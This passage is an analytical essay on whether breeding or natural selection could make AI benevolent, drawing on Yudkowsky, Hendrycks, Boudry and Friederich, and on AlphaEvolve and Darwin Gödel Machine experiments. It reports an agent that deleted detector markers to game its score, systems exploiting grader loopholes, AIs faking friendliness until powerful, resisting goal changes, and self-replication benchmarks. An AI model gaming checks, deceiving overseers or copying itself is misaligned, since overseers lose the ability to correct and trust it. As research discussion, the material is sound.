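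This objection is subtler than the common fear that evolution turns everything into a self-replicator. Selection favours a drive to survive or reproduce only when acting on that drive leads to more copies. Tierra's programs copied themselves, so selection made them better copiers and produced parasites. In the chess programme, a separate program copies the AIs based only on their results. A wish to reproduce makes no difference there, because an AI can affect its reproduction only by winning.

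The chess AI would still be dangerous if it became powerful enough. Yudkowsky thought that around 10^25 operations a second might be enough to produce a superintelligence by this crude method. He said he didn't know what it would be like, except that it probably wouldn't be Friendly.

His analysis also depends on the AI being unable to influence the programme in any other way. An AI that could alter the scoreboard, copy itself to another computer or talk the engineers into keeping it would get more copies by doing so. Selection could then favour this behaviour, and the instinct for self-preservation that was useless on the chessboard would become useful. A more capable AI has more ways to influence its surroundings, so this restriction gets harder to enforce as the breeding succeeds.

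### Precautions for a breeder

Yudkowsky didn't conclude that nobody could ever breed a Friendly AI. He listed the features of a project that "would probably work out okay":

- It starts from a Friendly AI that understands that its goals came from fallible programmers, and can therefore correct their mistakes.
- It breeds components one at a time, such as vision or planning, and protects the part that contains the goals.
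- Its test situations distinguish Friendly behaviour from other behaviour.
- It tries to produce Friendliness, and doesn't try to recreate human emotions such as the urge to return favours.
- Survival and copying depend entirely on the assigned task, so the AIs never have to fight for either.
- It checks each mutated design as early as possible, before running it if it can.

The AIs would help with the checking, because a Friendly AI would compete in the tournament to produce better successors for people's benefit, and so would also want to reject any mutation that damaged Friendliness. Yudkowsky proposed two screens. The first would use a tenth of the available computing power and ought to catch every such mutation, and the second would use all of it. If the second screen ever caught one the first had missed, the project would treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon that form of tournament.

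The scheme works well if the two screens fail independently. Suppose each misses one harmful mutation in a thousand. For every harmful mutation that both miss, the second screen catches about 999 that the first missed, so the project gets plenty of warning. But the same AI runs both screens, which differ only in how hard it thinks. A mutation that does harm in a way the AI doesn't understand could pass both and produce no warning.

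He also considered a wilder situation, in which Friendly AIs buy their own computers and reproduce within the economy. He thought such a community could police itself and "smash evolution flat". A fatal mutation would have to pass the screening, stay invisible to the AI and its neighbours once it affected behaviour, and help its carrier to reproduce. He considered a build-up of such mutations "unlikely verging on the absurd". He pointed out that humans still produce a real altruist now and then, though they could neither oppose their own evolution nor read their own code.

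He was probably too confident here. As with Moravec's Exes, a mutation that quietly reduced an AI's support for humans would help that AI reproduce, in this case by leaving it more money for computers. AIs from outside the community might also skip both the support and the policing, and so outgrow the community.

Hidden failures of this kind can also happen in practice, as when Ofria's filter bred programs that were slow only during the test. Yudkowsky suggested keeping copies of the original AI to watch for gradual change, which resembles Ofria's eventual solution of tracking each line of descent. But the original AI would have a harder job than Ofria's system, because it would have to judge the motives of descendants far more intelligent than itself.

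### How could a tester score benevolence?

Yudkowsky said that the tests must distinguish Friendly AIs from others, but his discussion of breeding doesn't explain how to write such a test. A tester could easily measure help by putting care robots in a ward and counting how many patients get water. To test for benevolence in the sense used here, the tester would include patients who can't pay and nurses who give no orders, and a robot that still brought water would seem to pass.

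But the programme copies robots that pass its tests, so helping always brings a reward during testing. A robot that wants thirsty people to have water and a robot that wants a high score will behave the same way until the tests end. Yudkowsky's argument about chess implies that selection should, if anything, favour the second robot, because its reasoning is shorter. Selection could therefore replace "help people because their welfare matters" with "do whatever the test rewards".

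A tester could disguise the tests so that the robots couldn't tell them from ordinary work. This would make the robots more likely to be kind in practice, since a robot that can't recognise a test has to behave well all the time. But disguising the tests gets harder as the robots become more intelligent, and Yudkowsky expected an AI whose goals had gone wrong to understand its position and pretend to be Friendly until it was powerful enough to stop.

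Looking inside the machine would be more reliable. Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" that would store every input to the AI, so that investigators could reconstruct any moment of its past and look for when it decided to hide something. He thought only very well-funded projects could afford one. Investigators would also need tools to interpret the AI's thoughts, and the evolved circuits of Thompson and de Garis suggest that breeding makes such interpretation harder.

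The remaining option is to keep the goals out of the breeding, as his precautions allow. Even this leaves some risk. A bred planning component might gradually stop suggesting actions that use a lot of energy, such as visits to patients at the far end of the ward. The robot's goals would still be kind, but it would never get the chance to act on them. Yudkowsky expected tests of each component to catch such interference.

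If the protection works, the robot is benevolent because somebody designed it that way, and selection improves only its skills. Yudkowsky's most favourable view of breeding therefore gives little reason to hope that selection itself makes machines kind.

### The case for self-modification

Yudkowsky preferred what he called a seed AI, a program that improves itself by understanding and rewriting its own code. He described natural evolution as designing and testing without any intelligence in the design. Evolution can't reject a change on the basis of its future effects, whereas a seed AI could predict that a change would make it faster but less concerned about people, and reject it.

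De Garis had worried that an AI which rewrites itself has no higher standard by which to judge changes to its most basic standards. Yudkowsky answered that it can judge them by its current goals. An AI that cares about people will reject a version of itself that doesn't, just as a parent would refuse a pill that removed their love for their children.

The same reasoning creates a problem if the original goals are wrong. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self would then pursue only two of its three goals, so it resists. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, which its programmers could help it correct. He also relied on the AI to predict the effects of its changes to itself. Moravec had doubted that even a superintelligence could do this well, and neither man could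 test whether it could.

Yudkowsky did, however, make a forecast about evolutionary search that later researchers could test. If trying out a change to an AI takes a lot of computing, it makes sense to think carefully about the change first. He posed this as a budgeting problem. Suppose there are 1,000 units of computing power and each test uses 10:

| Changes tried | Units of thought per change | Units of testing per change |
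|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The last row is blind mutation, which Yudkowsky expected to be worthwhile only for very small pieces of code. He thought intelligent changes would take over everywhere else. He called directed evolution a tool for "infant AIs" and found it hard to imagine a mature AI using it on anything bigger than a sorting routine.

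### Two restatements and a reply

Yudkowsky put the objection more generally in an essay on AI and global risk, written around 2006 and published in 2008. He warned against inventing reasons why some unspecified powerful process would be friendly. He wrote that natural selection "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". He argued that people had to choose a specific process and be able to justify expecting good effects from it.

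Yudkowsky (2012) returned to the subject in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* with the story of a neural network trained to recognise photographs of tanks. In the usual telling, all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days, and the network learned to recognise the weather instead. He admitted that the story might be apocryphal. It still illustrates his objection, because the test only rewarded telling two sets of photographs apart, which the network could do by the weather.

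The philosopher Colin Allen criticized the chapter in an accompanying commentary. He compared Yudkowsky's advice about choosing the right target to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He also thought Yudkowsky had drawn too sharp a line between engineering and evolution, because engineers, too, adapt inherited designs and repeatedly test and refine them, rather than starting with only a specification.

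Allen's point weakens any simple preference for design over breeding. Engineers who rely on tests can also lose whatever they forget to test. They still have an advantage if they understand why a design works, because they can notice a missing safeguard that no test covers. Yudkowsky himself said in 2001 that the two methods differ in degree, according to how much intelligence goes into each change.

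### AlphaEvolve and the price of a good idea

By 2025, language models could supply that intelligence. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google DeepMind that evolves computer programs. The user provides a simple starting program and a scoring program. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its collection, gives it to a language model along with other good attempts and their scores, and prompts the model to improve it. The system then runs the edited program, records the score and repeats.

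This is a genetic algorithm in which informed edits have replaced random ones, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. An edit might add a new way of measuring error, or replace a standard technique with a better one. The system found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

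Yudkowsky's budgeting problem has more than one answer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compared a powerful language model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed only about twice as many attempts, so it was roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions. Mixing in a cheap model sometimes worked better than using only powerful ones, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas added variety.

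His forecast was therefore right about intelligent changes but too dismissive of evolution. AlphaEvolve works on whole files with hundreds of lines of code, far more than a sorting routine. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, also announced its release to Google's customers that December. A defender could say that today's systems are still infants in Yudkowsky's sense, but the forecast would then be hard to test without a definition of maturity.

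With more intelligent mutations, selection still keeps only what the score tests. AlphaEvolve needs a program that can grade every attempt, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives mathematicians the job of designing tests whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Mathematicians can get these tests wrong, even though right and wrong are unusually clear in their field. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring program. For example, a program checking that a curve never falls below zero might test only a thousand points, and would pass a curve that dips below zero between them.

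AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity. A breeder could try to grade kindness the same way. Selection would then favour whatever the grading model scores as kind, and El and Zou's experiment with simulated customers showed that a model can learn to win over this kind of audience by making things up.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

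AlphaEvolve breeds programs for its users. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, bred coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. The name combines Darwin with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Since such proofs are impossible in practice, the researchers tested the changes instead. Each round goes like this:

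1. The system picks a parent from its archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's records of past tasks go to a language model, which suggests a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive along with its score.

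Only the code around the language model changed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Versions without an archive, or in which the original agent made all the changes, improved less.

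This case is more complicated than the chess tournament because each agent builds its own offspring. An agent that loses the ability to edit code can't produce any, so selection preserves that ability. But the system chooses each parent and instructs it to build offspring, so a wish to reproduce would make no difference, and the researchers don't report one. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but they warned that if the tests don't cover safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent's faults worse. Yudkowsky had made the same point about breeding.

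One of their side experiments shows how this can happen. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it hadn't, and made up the result. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that would prevent this. The agent's code put special markers in its records whenever it used a tool. The agent lost points if the markers also appeared in the model's own prose, because that meant the model was imitating a tool.

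One agent reduced the false reports and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes without solving the problem. It removed the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of gaming happened more often when they left the code visible.

The agent may not have been trying to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, which could have been ordinary tidying. Its intent did not affect its score, and a high score made the agent more likely to become a parent. A breeder looking only at the scores would have preferred it to the agent that made real progress.

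Newer systems give agents more control over their own improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents partly by how well their descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

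The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. For future versions, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the score, and perhaps including a part that can stop the rest of the system and that no agent can modify. Yudkowsky also wanted to protect the goals from mutation. The missing markers suggest that telling agents to leave such a part alone wouldn't be enough to protect it.

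## Wild selection or breeding: the dispute since 2004

Yudkowsky wrote about what one careful project could do if it bred an AI or let it rewrite itself. Later writers have mostly argued about AI development as a whole, in which many companies, customers and governments choose what to copy and nobody chooses for all of them. Some think this amounts to natural selection and expect it to produce selfish machines, while others think it is closer to dog breeding.

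### Survival without anything worth having

In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued that evolution need not keep producing things we value, even though it has gone from bacteria to people, because what reproduces best need not be valuable. He described two ways in which, once minds run as software, the ones that reproduce best could lack what we value.

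In one scenario, people replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the job better, perhaps beginning with arithmetic and ending with negotiation. Each replacement makes its owner more productive, so people who refuse fall behind. Eventually there may be only modules working together, with nobody conscious, while the economy keeps growing.

In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but give up everything except work. Humans put a lot of effort into jokes, art, dancing and sport. Bostrom suggested that this may have helped our ancestors partly because such things are hard to fake. A good joke, for example, shows a quick mind. Software minds might prove their quality in duller ways, such as letting a partner audit them. Fun would then use up resources without helping them compete, and minds that did without it could make more copies of themselves.

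Individual restraint wouldn't help, because those who held back would become rarer. Bostrom thought that under these conditions the only remedy would be for a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, to control evolution. It might be a world government or a dominant AI, and it could use taxes and subsidies to change what leads to copying. The taxes would work like the buyer's refusals in the robot-fleet example, but they would have to reach everyone, since one untaxed colony could eventually outgrow all the others.

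Bostrom presented these as possibilities, not forecasts. He was asking whether good lives would survive, not whether machines would be kind. But selection can remove care for people who can't repay it for the same reason it can remove dancing, because both use resources and produce no copies. His remedy is breeding on the scale of a civilisation, so what it protects depends on who sets the taxes.

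### The argument for selfish machines

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, turned this kind of worry into an explicit argument about AI companies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions, so selection will act on them.
2. Competition will weaken people's control over AI development, so natural selection may become a dominant force in it.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It favours altruism only in special circumstances, which won't hold between AIs and humans.
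4. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish towards humans.

He supports the second premise mainly with a story. A company checks everything its advertising AI produces. After a year without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. Later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire, because rivals have done so and are pulling ahead. Some companies also loosen the rules from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law", which leaves their AIs every option they had before and adds a few more.

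He also points to a trend of developers giving up some control at each step in exchange for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself. Large language models then picked up abilities that their makers had neither planned nor foreseen. This is fair evidence that competition can favour systems nobody understands well. It also suggests that makers might be slow to notice if those systems were selfish, though it isn't evidence that they are.

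Hendrycks argues that although people choose which AIs to build, competition leaves them little freedom in that choice. If one firm breeds a gentler but less profitable agent, he says, another will sell the harsher one. He therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection and sees little use in distinguishing it from breeding.

He defines "selfish" broadly, which makes his conclusion easier to reach than it looks. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no idea what a human is. The same definition would cover a combine harvester. Even if successful AIs will be selfish in this sense, the claims that they will lie to people or fight them need separate evidence.

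### Ravens, cows and chimpanzees

For his third premise, Hendrycks goes through the ways in which evolution has produced helpful behaviour and asks whether each would cover humans.

AIs would stop reciprocating with humans once humans had little to offer, as with the mine that could make its own parts. Hendrycks compares humans in that position to ravens, with which people rarely cooperate, but expects AIs to still have good reasons to cooperate with one another.

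Kin selection wouldn't make AIs benevolent toward humans either. Hendrycks notes that we are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, but his conclusion also follows from the correct version.

Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups of cheats. This would protect humans only if a group of humans and AIs did better than a group of AIs alone, and he compares the mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. Competition between groups can make their members more vicious towards outsiders, as it has with chimpanzees.

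According to Hendrycks, the hope that clever machines will reason their way to kindness depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that the machines will act on them. A machine that concluded it should maximise pleasure might replace us with AIs that get more pleasure from the same energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill us or lie to us but still not care how our lives went.

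These arguments are strongest against anyone who expects kindness to appear unaided, and they don't rule out building it in. Hendrycks favours an artificial "conscience", a separate module that examines an agent's possible actions and blocks the unacceptable ones. He also proposes a coalition of AIs and humans to resist any AI that tries to seize power. Both have to be designed, and he expects selection to keep working against them.

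### The breeder's reply

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich, philosophers at Ghent and Groningen, agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a minimal definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

Hendrycks had used the example of lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate again sooner. Unlike with lions, people choose which dogs breed, and they often put down a dog that attacks humans or at least keep it from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for both species, but the aggression that helps a lion reproduce makes a dog less likely to.

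Boudry and Friederich distinguish wild selection from breeding by who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Engineers also understand a little of what they are doing, so they can make large deliberate changes, and firms borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. These differences make AI a poor match for evolution in the wild.

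They add that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power, under strict regulation, has also become one of the safest sources per unit of energy.

Airlines are a limited precedent because their customers are on the plane and share the risk of a crash. Nuclear power is a better precedent for harm to outsiders, since a reactor's neighbours may not be its customers, but regulators did much of the selecting there. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it can fail in so many ways and its makers understand it less well than engineers understand reactors. They compare those makers to farmers who bred useful crops before anyone knew how heredity worked,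 and who sometimes got poisonous potatoes.

They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have bred dogs for fighting and an army could breed AIs to be lethal. Assuming breeders get what they select for, selection will produce care for humans only if the breeders want it and can recognise it.

### Pretending to be tame

Breeders could find it difficult to recognise selfishness in an AI that understood how they were choosing, because it might hide its selfishness and be selected anyway. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument risks being circular, because an AI must already have selfish motives to hide them. For natural selection to be the cause, the deception would also have to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without any developer responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

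Ofria's filter is a partial counterexample, since it gradually bred programs that evaded his test even though they had no motive to hide. He eventually stopped them, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that an attentive breeder can respond. But he could judge the programs by their copying speed, and a model's attitude to people is harder to measure.

### What would make the danger real

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion if AIs "go feral", as farm animals do when they escape and choose their own mates. The conditions are fairly specific:

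- AIs copy themselves without human supervision.
- The copies vary in ways that their own copies inherit.
- They compete for resources such as computing time and money.
- This goes on for many generations.

They think such AIs might well seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. This could happen through an accidental release, or someone could set it up deliberately. As an example of a deliberate setup, they cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army walling off a huge tract of land where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to build offspring.

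Even then, they doubt that blind selection would last, because superintelligent AIs could design their own successors and would have no reason to submit to such a clumsy process. Moravec had agreed that his Exes would redesign themselves, but still expected selection to decide which of them survived. Either way, humans gain little, because AIs that design their successors will do so by their own standards. The two philosophers also set aside the worry that a machine might protect itself only to keep pursuing its goal, since that danger doesn't depend on selection.

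### Foxes and a stranger's hand

The best-known attempt to breed an animal for its attitude to people began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started selecting silver foxes for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the experiment's first forty years in a 1999 article, *Early Canid Domestication*.

The founding foxes were 30 males and 100 females from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. Some pups fled or bit, others tolerated being touched, and a few wagged their tails and whined. The experimenters graded each fox at seven or eight months and bred only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. They kept the foxes mostly in cages and did not train them, so that any tameness would have to come from their genes.

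The researchers soon needed a new top grade for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. In the tenth generation, 18 per cent of pups reached this grade, rising to 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by the time Trut wrote. After 12 generations, the selected foxes' resting level of stress hormones was a little over half that of unselected foxes, and it later halved again.

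Critics dispute that the experiment began with wild foxes. In a 2020 paper, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of those farm foxes were already friendly, and some had the white patches that later reports treated as side effects of breeding for tameness. The experiment therefore didn't turn wild foxes into pets in a few decades. The finding about tameness itself is less affected, because tameness kept rising under selection and fell in a separate line that the institute bred for aggression.

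This is encouraging for anyone hoping to breed benevolent AI, because selecting foxes for calm behaviour also made them less afraid. But a frightened fox can't recognise that the approaching hand is part of a test and act calm until the test ends, so losing its fear was probably the easiest way to pass. A capable AI may find it easier to fake the behaviour being selected for. Tameness is also different from benevolence. These foxes enjoyed human company, but nobody tested whether they would give up food to help a person.

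### Beetles and a head count

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles by selecting whole populations, as described in his 1976 paper *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium*. Each population began with 16 adults in a container of flour. After 37 days he counted the adults. In one treatment he founded the next generation from the populations with the fewest adults, and in another from those with the most.

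Wade's low-number lines ended up with far fewer adults, and the lines began to diverge within three or four generations. Later measurements showed that, among other changes, beetles in the low-number lines ate more of one another's eggs and young. Restrained breeding was not the main cause of the lower numbers, although some biologists had supposed that selection between groups would lead animals to breed less when food was short and so spare the group a famine.

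The head count would give the same score to a population that lays 20 eggs and raises them all as to one that lays 200 and eats 180. Flour beetles already ate their young occasionally, so selection could increase cannibalism, and any increase improved a population's score. Wade wanted to know whether selection between groups could change a population, and it did, so the experiment would have failed only if the aim had been to breed beetles that didn't harm each other.

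Belyaev's test was much closer to what he wanted, since a fox that welcomes a person's hand is more or less what people mean by a tame fox. A company choosing among care robots might use either kind of measure. If it keeps the robots that draw the fewest complaints, it may get kind robots or ones that discourage patients from complaining. Watching how the robots handle frightened patients would be closer to Belyaev's test.

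### Who copies today's models

The developers of the most widely used commercial AI models act as breeders. They train each model, keep its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on servers they control, and decide when to replace it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will at first continue to decide which systems get computing resources, and so which lines grow. But it also predicts that future AIs' traits will depend increasingly on how well earlier AIs design and spread their descendants.

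Customers can press the breeder to keep a model it wants to drop. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had withdrawn that spring. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. Users had again rewarded a model for pleasing them. Hendrycks had predicted something like this in 2023, when he listed charm among the traits that would make people object to switching an AI off. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after bringing it back.

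No one has final control over open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Thousands of people copy and alter them, and popular versions become the basis for others. Humans still make each copy, so these models haven't gone feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense. But no single breeder can recall a bad version once others have copied it, and its developer can only stop offering it.

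### Copying is not yet evolving

An AI could escape its breeders only if it could copy itself. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that separately test whether a model can get money and computers, obtain its own weights, start running on a new machine and stay there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task. The models could rent computers and steal weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that conclusion can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

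Other researchers have tested the whole process in controlled settings. Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite this as evidence that systems can copy themselves without explicit prompting. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which language models exploited security flaws in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues grant that this ability didn't come from evolution, but argue that it makes evolution possible.

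Exact copies still lack the variation that selection needs. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about most computer viruses, which spread without mutating.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) adds the variation in a closed experiment, in which a language model reproduced and its offspring inherited changes. The model relied on its surroundings to run its code, train the offspring and sample text from them, much as a virus relies on a host cell. Selection made the model better at copying itself. Most mutations fell in its code and were lethal, and a line that learned to copy itself perfectly stopped evolving.

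In longer lines of descent, material that affected selection adapted, and the rest drifted. Yudkowsky had predicted that kindness would drift in the same way in an AI bred to play chess, but this experiment selected only for copying and didn't test kindness.

### How much control is enough

Boudry restated his case in 2026 in *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary responding to the paper *Evolvable AI*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought the paper overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues replied that with stakes this high, regulators shouldn't wait for certainty.

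They also argued that breeding can go wrong without any escape. As AI systems get more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare disasters. Suppose a care robot does something fatal once in a million tasks. A breeder who watches 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the robots then carry out 100 million tasks, about 100 people die. Even a breeder who watches honestly for exactly the right thing could therefore copy the fault.

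Their proposed remedy is close to Bostrom's. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the three is based, reports that they recommend keeping the "reproduction" of AI systems under absolute and complete centralised human control. Stuff South Africa notes that they expect breeder-like control to make disaster less likely but never to remove the chance of escape. Applied literally, absolute control would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models. It would also settle only who selects, and a central authority could select for obedience to itself as easily as for care of the sick.

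In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators who want to step in before breeding turns into wild evolution need a way to measure how close a system is to that point. They want regulators to examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. That makes sense, since a model that can't change might still run inside software that copies and rewrites its instructions.

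### Inheriting an AI

Under one idea, selection itself would tie an AI's success to a human's. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers what would happen if parents passed the contents of their AI on to their children. Over many generations, the person and the AI might become a single unit of selection. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a later paper by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that develops the idea, which it calls speculative. They compare the union of person and AI to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced the complex cells that make up plants and animals.

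An AI that passes only from parent to child can outlast its human only if that human has children who survive. Selection should therefore favour AIs that keep their humans alive, healthy and fertile, even if the humans have nothing to trade. This differs from a trading relationship, in which a partner can leave for someone richer.

This arrangement probably comes closer than any other form of undirected selection to protecting people who have nothing to trade, but it favors AIs whose owners have more descendants. An AI that nudged its owner into having six unwanted children would spread faster than one that respected a wish for none. Selection would not favor bringing water to a bedridden man who was past having children, unless he still helped to raise his grandchildren. The arrangement would also need to stop AIs from passing between strangers. Software is easy to copy, and an AI that could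 move to a new household would no longer depend on the survival of the family it left.
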